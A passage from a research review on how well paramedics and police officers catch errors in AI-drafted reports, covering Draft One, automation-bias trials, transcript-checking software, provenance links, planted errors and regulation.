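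Some of the recommendations also work against careful review. Hou and colleagues propose one-tap confirmation and sensible defaults that staff need only correct. These would save a crew effort during a call, but they would also let the crew accept an entry without reading it.

The experiment with Greek teachers suggested that stated caution is weak evidence of careful checking. Hou and colleagues asked participants about imagined systems and, when inviting suggestions, told them to assume the AI was 100% accurate. A paramedic who wants an editable draft and fears its errors may intend to check it carefully but no longer do so by the fourth call of a night shift. The user requirements that Hedderson and colleagues gathered from Canadian paramedics have the same limitation.

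Fear of liability might make paramedics check more, since they know they will be held responsible for mistakes. It could also make them check only the entries they expect a lawyer to ask about. To find out, researchers would have to give paramedics drafts with known errors and observe what they do.

### How software drafts police reports

Police officers already review machine-generated reports of events they attended, and the tools that produce these reports resemble those in ambulance services. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* groups the products by whether they work from typed facts, a spoken interview with the officer, or body-camera audio.

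The best-known product for drafting police reports is Draft One, which uses body-camera audio and is sold by the camera maker Axon. According to the civil liberties group ACLU (2024), the officer selects a recording, the software transcribes it, and OpenAI's GPT-4 turns the transcript into a first-person narrative. The draft therefore reads as the officer's own account before the officer has written anything. An investigation by the digital rights group EFF (2025) found that the software uses the speech but not the video. As with ambulance transcripts, anything an officer saw but did not say aloud is missing.

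Axon built several features into its software to make officers read the draft. The draft contains bracketed placeholders where the officer should add details. Departments can require officers to write a minimum amount of text themselves, and the software can insert deliberate errors for the officer to find. At the end, the officer signs a statement that they have reviewed the report and made the necessary edits.

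*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a stricter version of the placeholders. The officer must edit every statement marked "INSERT" before continuing, and then sign with their full name. The designers intended these steps to minimise automation bias, and they do ensure that the officer deals with each marked gap. But an officer could fill in every gap without reading the unmarked sentences between them, and so miss an error there.

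Officers and departments can also bypass such features. EFF points out that an officer can quickly delete the placeholders instead of filling them in. Axon told one Colorado department that, on at least three occasions, a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025), drawing on a Mother Jones investigation, reported that some departments had switched safeguards off.

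### Time spent on the drafts

Axon quoted an officer whose agency had cut report-writing time by 82% with Draft One. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the claim with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 to use the software and 43 to write as usual. The Draft One group watched a 17-minute training video that repeatedly stressed verifying the narrative and taught officers to describe aloud what they saw and did.

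For 755 reports, the researchers measured the time from opening to submission. Reports with AI took an estimated 30 minutes less on average, but a few very long reports made this estimate so uncertain that the true effect could range from about 107 minutes saved to about 48 minutes lost. Among the 496 reports that officers finished within an hour, the difference was less than half a minute. This estimate is more precise but excludes the long reports, where a draft might help most. An analysis of 6,084 reports from a full year also found no significant saving.

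Officers may have spent the writing time they saved on reviewing the drafts, since they might have finished sooner if they had simply signed them. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial. According to EFF, their deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts had cut into the time saved by generating them. Manchester also stopped using the tool, and Techdirt reported that officers there had spent much of their time removing, correcting and adding text.

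These accounts are evidence against the strongest version of the prediction, that people stop reading as soon as software writes for them. They do not show how well the officers read. Adams and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they suggest other reasons why the software did not save time. Many officers already used templates for common offences, and much of the work is entering details of people and property, which the software did not do. An ambulance service that timed its crews would face the same ambiguity, because the structured fields of a patient care report take time whether a person or software writes the narrative.

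The officers in the trial were also new to the tool. Quinn, a former deputy police chief interviewed for RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), expects people to check new software carefully at first and become complacent as they get used to it. This is a judgment from experience, and no trial seems to have followed officers' checking long enough to test it.

In the same interview, Adams described a later survey in which about half of the officers who had used Draft One believed it had saved them time. Adams regards this belief as plainly false and attributes it to confirmation bias. That goes slightly too far, because a trial that finds no average saving cannot rule out that some officers saved time while others lost it. Still, the survey is a good reason not to rely on users' impressions of how they work with a draft, since officers who can misjudge how long a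 report took could also misjudge how carefully they read the draft.

Associated Press (2024) reported that Matt Gilmore, a police sergeant in Oklahoma City, let software write his report on a search for suspects with a police dog. He called the report "100% accurate", although it included a fact he did not remember hearing. The microphone may well have caught something he missed, but he could not have confirmed that from memory. His description was justified only if he or someone else had checked the recording.

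### Supervisors who read the finished reports

Police supervisors approve reports about events they usually did not see, much as an ambulance service's quality reviewers do. In a second experiment, Adams and colleagues (2026) recruited 92 supervisors who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. The supervisors made 354 assessments of 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which ones involved AI. According to the ACLU, 20 of the 80 reports did.

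Supervisors did no better than chance at telling AI-assisted reports from unassisted ones. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete and less accurate, and the difference in accuracy was enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Yet they approved about 22% of each kind.

The accuracy result could be due to chance. It was one of six ratings and had a *p*-value of 0.038. If there were no real differences and the ratings were independent, at least one of the six would reach that level about one time in five. All six ratings were less favorable to the AI-assisted reports, which Adams and colleagues count as further evidence, but a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several scales. There was no difference in overall quality.

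The ACLU takes the ratings as a sign that AI drafts do not fool experienced managers. The approval rates support a more pessimistic reading, because whatever the supervisors noticed did not change which reports they approved. Neither reading gives a detection rate, because the ratings recorded how accurate a report seemed to supervisors, not how many known errors they found.

The police study *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false details, then took memory tests. The false details impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially among those who identified strongly with the police.

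Unlike the earlier misinformation experiments, this one used the kind of document an officer would review. But its participants had only read about the incident, so their memories may have been easier to change than those of someone who was at the incident. The effect of identifying with the police may matter for paramedics, who could trust a report more if it appears to come from their own crew, but nobody has tested this.

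### Errors caught, and errors nobody can trace

The best-known mistake in a generated police report comes from Heber City, Utah, where a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The body camera had picked up a Disney film playing in the background, according to OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026). Any reader would catch this error, but if the film had been a crime drama, the software might have attributed a plausible threat to someone in the house.

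Officers in an Indiana city of about 70,000 people noticed many errors in Form One, a simpler Axon product that is meant to put names and addresses into the right parts of a report. According to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026), one officer wrote that corrections had increased the time needed for a form from 30 seconds to three minutes. Names and addresses are easy to compare with a driving licence, and errors this frequent give officers reason to keep checking.

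In England, Hertfordshire Constabulary tried software that transcribed calls, summarised them and drafted reports, and then stopped using it. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), which describes the trial, warns that such transcripts still contain mistakes that can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and that these mistakes are more likely when someone has a strong accent or a victim is crying. It argues, without measuring this, that officers are unlikely to correct the mistakes because they will not remember the whole conversation and comparing the transcript with the audio takes too long. The argument applies equally to a paramedic who has spent half an hour with a distressed patient.

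As with clinicians' feedback on AI scribes, these examples include only errors that somebody noticed, and journalists prefer to report the absurd ones. An error that an officer missed would stay in the signed report, where a reader would probably take it for the officer's own words.

The design of Draft One makes such errors hard to trace. EFF found that the software did not store its first draft or any later version, so the draft was gone once the officer pasted the text into the report and closed the window. An Axon product manager said the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers. If a signed report contained a false statement, nobody could tell from the text whether it came from the software or the officer.

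The missing drafts also make it impossible to count how many errors officers correct. EFF could find only logs showing that an officer had requested a draft, signed the declaration or changed a setting. Some departments could not list the reports that had started as AI drafts. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida could, by searching its reports for the disclosure sentence, and found more than 3,000 from about four months.

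### Prosecutors' objections and new laws

Prosecutors use police reports to decide on charges, and the ACLU notes that the reports are often the only official account of an incident. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, a 2025 law review article by Ferguson, examines how a language model's errors could enter criminal cases through these reports.

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any police narrative produced with the help of AI, according to EFF's July 2025 account. They did not object to the technology in principle and hoped to rely on it in future. One concern was that officers would miss errors, even though they must declare under penalty of perjury that a narrative is accurate. Clark of the prosecutor's office predicted, without reporting a test, that some errors would be so small that "they will be missed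 in review" (quoted in Rude Vulture's *Police increasingly using Generative AI to Write Police Reports Despite Great Dangers*).

Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025), a brief from a network of American prosecutors, says that vendors keep their algorithms secret from the police and everyone else in the legal system. It acknowledges that the software could, in theory, reduce human errors such as leaving out minor details or writing the report late.

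An officer may also have to defend the report in court a year or more after signing it. Quinn's worst case is an officer who says under cross-examination, in effect, that the AI wrote the report and they only signed it. Adams argues that people remember less of a report they reviewed than of one they wrote. A paramedic giving evidence about a death could have the same trouble.

Two states had regulated AI-written police reports by October 2025. Utah requires police to disclose that they used AI. California's SB 524 goes further, as Ferguson explains in AM 920 The Answer's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*. It requires agencies to mark every AI-assisted report, record who used the AI and which recordings it drew on, and keep the first draft. The bill required agencies to keep that draft for as long as the final report, and EFF concluded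 that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply.

Labelling a report as machine-drafted alerts prosecutors and defence lawyers to possible errors but does not show them which sentences are wrong. If police also keep the first draft and the recording, an independent reviewer could compare them with the signed report, list the draft's errors and work out what share the officer caught.

The recording would not expose every error, since it may be noisy and shows events only from the officer's position. But it would allow a count of the errors it does expose, which no police force seems to have published. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI tools for body-camera video, notes that evaluators have judged such tools on user acceptance and time saved, not on whether their output matches the evidence.

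California's law applies to law enforcement agencies, so it does not require ambulance services to keep the software's first drafts. A service that discards those drafts cannot tell whether its crews are catching mistakes or the software is making few errors.

### From police reports to patient care reports

The comparison with police is useful because officers and paramedics review drafts in very similar circumstances. Each attends a noisy event, receives a confidently worded draft, and signs it as their own account, which a court may later examine. They may also be tired and have another call waiting.

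The two kinds of report differ in what they contain, what could expose an error and who reads them next.

| | Police report | Patient care report |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | A threat attributed to the wrong speaker; an act of aggression that did not happen | A wrong drug or dose; a left-out allergy |
| Recording of the event | Usually body-camera footage | Often none |
| Other independent records | Radio and dispatch logs | Monitor readings and drug logs |
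| Early readers | Supervisors and prosecutors | Hospital clinicians, sometimes within the hour |
| Who might challenge it | A defence lawyer | A clinician who finds a contradiction |

Police officers can replay footage, so they should find it easier than paramedics to check what people said. Paramedics should find it easier to check a pulse or blood pressure if the monitor has stored the reading. Even an excellent study of police officers could therefore overestimate how well paramedics catch a misattributed remark and provide almost no evidence about how well they catch a wrong dose.

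Police and ambulance reports also have different readers. A defendant has a strong reason to contest a false statement, although *From Weapons to Events* notes that the police hold the footage and the software's logs, and defendants see them only through disclosure. A patient may never read the ambulance report, but a hospital doctor can examine the patient and correct some errors the same day, while a false line in a police report may stand until a hearing months later.

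Officers may also have a stake in the disputed facts, for instance when a report describes their own use of force. They could then accept a draft that favours their account more readily, regardless of how much they trust the machine. Paramedics can have a similar interest after a treatment error, but on most calls they have little to gain from a wrong entry.

No published study appears to have measured what share of the errors in a generated report paramedics or police officers detect, although police have used these tools for longer. The ambulance trials tested correct advice or workload, the interviews recorded opinions, and the police studies measured time, perceived quality and memory. An estimate for paramedics still has to use detection rates from physicians and radiologists, who were checking other documents under easier conditions.

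## Which safeguards make reviewers catch more

A paramedic can catch an error only if some evidence contradicts it and they use that evidence. Warnings and training encourage paramedics to use the evidence they already have, while recordings, monitor logs and earlier review give them more of it. Researchers have tested a few of these safeguards, mostly on doctors. Support for the others comes from reasoning or from experiments on other questions.

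### Warnings about doubtful advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran the nudge trial mentioned earlier, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

Physicians in the control group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. The rating averaged the verdicts of three other language models. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the second group's reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

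That average covers all six cases, three of which had faulty recommendations. If the whole gain came from those three, it averaged about 15 points in them, but some of it may have come from green lights that encouraged physicians to use good advice. In the earlier Pakistani trial, flawed recommendations lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points, so a nudge with this average gain might recover around half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

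Qazi and colleagues tested both cues together, so either could have produced the effect. An ambulance service would need to know which one did, because telling crews how often drafts are wrong takes almost no work once someone has measured it, whereas rating each draft requires more software.

A rating may also work less well for reports. Three language models can each diagnose a written case and disagree with ChatGPT, but they cannot work out whether a patient is allergic to penicillin. If the speech recogniser misheard a drug name, all three would receive the same wrong word. A single light for the whole draft also would not show the paramedic which of its dozens of statements to check, and paramedics who saw a green light might not check any of them.

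### Leaving doubtful passages blank

Software could instead withhold its low-confidence output. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 American hospital clinicians. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat the patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination.

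The clinicians reviewed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw a prediction about each disease, whether it was right or wrong. The remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones. The table covers only the decisions for which the software would withhold its prediction.

| Outcome | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
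|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed more needed ones than they did without AI. They may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient did not have the disease, although all of them had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The diseases with a visible prediction may also have come to mind more easily.

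Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support and 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced users were older and more often physicians. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the overall rise.

A draft report that leaves doubtful passages blank could have the same effect. If the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, a blank is safer than an invented aspirin allergy, but a hurried paramedic might read it as "none". A specific prompt such as "allergy answer inaudible: ask the patient" makes that mistake less likely. It also alerts the reviewer to the missing information, which is easy to overlook in a smooth narrative that never mentions allergies.

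The researchers gave the software an advantage by using the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Report software has to estimate which passages are doubtful without knowing the correct text, and a speech recogniser that turns "clonidine" into "Klonopin" may assign the wrong word a high confidence score.

### Software that compares the draft with the transcript

An automated checker is usually a second language model that reads the transcript and the draft and reports problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox and colleagues, August 2026) tested checkers on 495 pairs of clinic notes. The notes in each pair were identical except for one planted error. In 293 pairs the faulty note lacked a fact from the transcript, and in 202 it contained added or altered content.

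Eight simple checkers gave the faulty note the worse score in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, counting ties as half. For left-out facts, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would produce 50%. A checker can search the transcript for support for an invented "lungs clear" and find none, but it can't check for a missing allergy this way because the draft contains no statement about the allergy to look up.

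In normal use, a checker has only one version of the note. One of the eight designs flagged 42% of notes that left out a fact, but also 32% of complete notes. Rewording the instructions or asking the model eight times changed how often it flagged notes but didn't make it much better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones.

Reversing the search worked better. The checker lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways. One method extracts the facts, grades their importance and checks them in separate steps, and raises a flag if a critical fact is missing. The other puts the procedure into one long prompt and lets the model reason through it.

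| Checker | Notes with a left-out fact that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged | What the reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple design with under 10% false alarms | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact, its importance and the transcript quotation |
| Single long prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

For facts graded critical, the detection rate was 39.7% with separate steps and 58.9% with the single prompt. The separate steps cost about 45 cents per note and the single prompt about 5 cents. A crew would probably find a flag from the separate steps easier to act on, because it names the fact. But the separate steps were poor at finding invented content, so a service would need another checker alongside them.

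Suppose 15% of drafts omit a fact, as in the audit of three scribes. Among 1,000 drafts, the single prompt would correctly flag about 55 and wrongly flag about 53. About half of the flags would be false, compared with 82% of the warnings the Copenhagen dispatchers received, so crews would have more reason to heed them. But the prompt would miss about 95 faulty drafts. About 11% of unflagged drafts would lack a fact, only a little below the original 15%, so a paramedic who treats the absence of a flag as proof that a draft is complete would be over-trusting the checker.

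The single prompt did worse on real notes than on constructed ones. When Fox and colleagues ran it on 261 notes from commercial scribes, it flagged 85.1% of those with a verified omission and 44.2% of those that had passed the audit. With a stricter threshold chosen on these notes, the figures fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real omissions that the audit missed. Even so, an ambulance service would have to choose a threshold using its own reports rather than adopt one set on clinic notes.

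Both methods also nearly always failed when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The separate steps flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. Often little information is lost, but a doctor who reads only the allergy field will not see an allergy that appears only in the narrative.

A checker that has only the transcript cannot find what the transcript left out. If the speech recogniser dropped the word "penicillin", the draft and the transcript will agree, and the checker will pass both. A narrative generated from chart fields may have no transcript to check it against.

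### Links from the draft to its source

Links from a summary to its source can help reviewers catch invented content and check faster. *Traceable Text* (2024) reports an experiment in which about 20 people answered questions about medical notes and AI-generated summaries of them. In some tasks, each phrase in the summary linked to the matching passage in the note. When the summary contained invented content, readers answered correctly 70% of the time with links and 12.5% without. Links also reduced the time taken from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. Readers were similarly confident either way, so those without links were mostly unaware of how poorly they were doing.

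These effects are large, but the questions directed readers to particular facts, whereas a paramedic reviewing a draft has to decide which sentences to check. The links also led to written notes, which are easier to check than a noisy recording.

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested software that links each sentence of an AI summary to the most similar sentence in the original record. The 46 clinicians and medical students who tried it gave it a high average usability score, 86 out of 100, but the study did not measure whether they caught more errors. Because "takes warfarin" and "does not take warfarin" are similar sentences, a link can lead to text that contradicts the summary. Reviewers can catch the contradiction if they follow the link, but will be misled if they take its presence as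 proof.

Unlike links to a transcript, links to audio can expose mistakes by the speech recogniser. The scribe company Abridge offers them. A clinician highlights text in the note, sees the matching passage of the transcript and can play the recording, according to Abridge's user guide, *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*. The guide reports no test of the feature. The Seattle pilot would have to keep recordings to offer the same feature, which would raise privacy questions about patients and bystanders.

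When a report leaves something out, the reviewer has no link to click for the missing information. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* suggests that physicians may need access to the source. Links from the transcript to the report might help. If the software shaded every part of the transcript that it had used, the patient's remark about penicillin would stand out because it was unshaded. Some readers in the *Traceable Text* experiment noticed passages in the original that the summary had not covered, but the experiment did not test whether links help people find omissions.

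### Monitor logs and review before leaving the hospital

Ambulance monitors store timed pulse, blood pressure and oxygen readings, a record that most clinics lack. Software could compare each number in the narrative with this log and flag any mismatch. The Chinese hospital that transferred readings directly from its monitors had fewer wrong entries afterwards, which supports using the log as the source, but the hospital did not test software that flags mismatches.

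Some mismatches would be false alarms. A paramedic may have counted the pulse by hand because movement disturbed the monitor, or the monitor's clock may differ from the dispatcher's. A log also cannot confirm what the patient said about pain, allergies or medicines, but if a service used it to check the numbers, paramedics could spend the time they have on checking those statements.

Reviewing the draft before leaving the hospital would help paramedics catch more errors. They remember more then, their crewmate is still there, and the patient or a relative may be able to clear up a doubtful answer. This is based on memory research and the loss of evidence after a call, rather than on a trial comparing early and late review.

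The early check takes time when the ambulance could be available for another patient. Two extra minutes on each of eight calls would take 16 minutes out of a shift. A service could limit the check to items that are both dangerous to get wrong and hard to recover later, such as allergies, regular medicines, doses and the time symptoms began, and leave the rest for a quieter moment. On a call like the fall from the ladder, the crew could also ask the patient again whether he hit his head.

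### Planted errors

A service could measure how often its crews catch errors by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many the crews correct. Signatures don't show this. If the service planted one error in each of 50 drafts and crews corrected 30, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a plausible range of about 46% to 72%. Five planted errors per paramedic would be too few to estimate any individual's rate reliably.

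The planted errors should include omitted facts, which are hard to create. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinic notes, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Planted errors can also be easier to find than real ones. One of the automated checkers correctly ranked 94% of the constructed pairs with added or altered content, but only 83% of the pairs built on errors that physicians had labelled in a separate collection.

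Planting errors in live reports is risky because a crew may miss one and send it to the hospital. The software would have to remove every planted error before the report left the ambulance. Practice drafts avoid this risk, but crews may read them more carefully than real ones. A third option is to keep the first draft and any recording, as California requires of police. An independent reviewer could then look for real errors that the crew missed.

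Planted errors might also keep crews alert, since crews would know that some drafts were wrong. Axon's police software can insert errors for this purpose. This may not help officers catch more of the software's own mistakes, because they may learn to look for the kind of error that is usually planted.

### Training

The evidence that training helps is weak. According to its registration, the nudge trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, required participants to have at least ten hours of instruction on language models, yet they still benefited from a warning. Like the earlier Pakistani trial, it had no untrained group, so the physicians might have done even worse without that instruction.

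Some educators let students experience the problem for themselves. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on the limits of AI and then worked with a chatbot in a purpose-built application. An exercise for paramedics could use a recorded call and a draft that omits an allergy. General advice to be careful seems less promising, since the students in the prescribing experiment were clearly told to check the drug reference and still often followed the faulty alerts.

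Training could also teach medics to say their findings aloud, such as "lungs clear on both sides" after listening to the chest, so that the software can transcribe them. This would reduce omissions without relying on anyone to notice them later, although crews may have good reasons not to say some findings in front of the patient.

### Who has to review

Health authorities generally make the clinician who used the software responsible for checking its output. In a July 2026 letter, health service leaders and the medicines regulator told English hospital and ambulance trusts that users remain responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" any output before anyone relies on it for patient care (NHS England, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, 2026). They also asked boards to consider the risk of automation bias.

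The same letter announced that some products which only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review do not count as medical devices. This replaced the position in NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* that summarising was likely to make a product a device. Catching errors in those products' output therefore depends more on the clinician's review. The guidance asks organisations to audit their clinical documentation continually and to analyse the results independently of the manufacturer.

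*Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents from several countries, 13 of them directly about AI scribes. Clinician review was the central safeguard in those 13, but they contained little guidance on how to do it or how long it should take. Ontario's privacy commissioner goes further than most by requiring software to mark unreviewed content and block its disclosure until someone has verified it. An ambulance service that copied this rule would stop unread drafts from reaching the hospital, but might also delay information that a doctor needs at once.

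English testers found errors in the summaries of every AI scribe they tried, and Atiku notes their warning that a scribe's accuracy can change when its supplier updates the software. A crew that has learned where one version makes mistakes may then check the wrong parts of the next version's summaries.

The American guidance described earlier, from the state ambulance officials' association and San Francisco's agency, also holds the crew accountable. Accountability alone does not give a paramedic more time to check the draft or more evidence to check it against.

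### Whether checking uses up the time saved

A service that buys report software to save time may object that careful review would cancel the saving, and savings in clinics are often small enough for this to happen. In a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, doctors using one AI scribe cut average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to Medical Economics (2026). Those using another saved no significant time.

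The better product saved doctors 41 seconds, net of any checking they already did. If they spent those 41 seconds on extra checking, they could check about 14 statements at three seconds each, fewer than half of those in a typical generated clinic note. At ten seconds each, they could check four.

Results on documentation time in emergency departments are mixed. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) reviews a pilot in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes in adult patients' notes when using an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes when using a human one. That comparison does not show whether the AI was slower than no scribe. In another study, documentation during the shift took 2 minutes 45 seconds with an AI scribe and 3 minutes 50 seconds without. But physicians chose when to use the scribe and did so for only 11% of eligible patients, mostly less urgent cases,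 which may have been quicker to document anyway.

In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, clinicians' online accounts describe spending less effort on writing and more on checking, and sometimes having to reconstruct reasons the draft had left out. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, examined six evaluations of scribes in use, none of which had measured the scribes' effects on clinical reasoning. A short documentation time could therefore mean that the software is efficient or that the reviewer barely read the draft.

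The objection applies most strongly to checking every statement with equal care. Crews could let software check the numbers against the monitor and spend their own time on allergies, medicines, doses and denials. Links could make each check quicker, as they did for the readers who answered more accurately in less time. Atiku recommends that organisations protect time for review. For an ambulance service, that would mean counting review time as part of the call, even if the software then saves no time and its only benefit is better reports.
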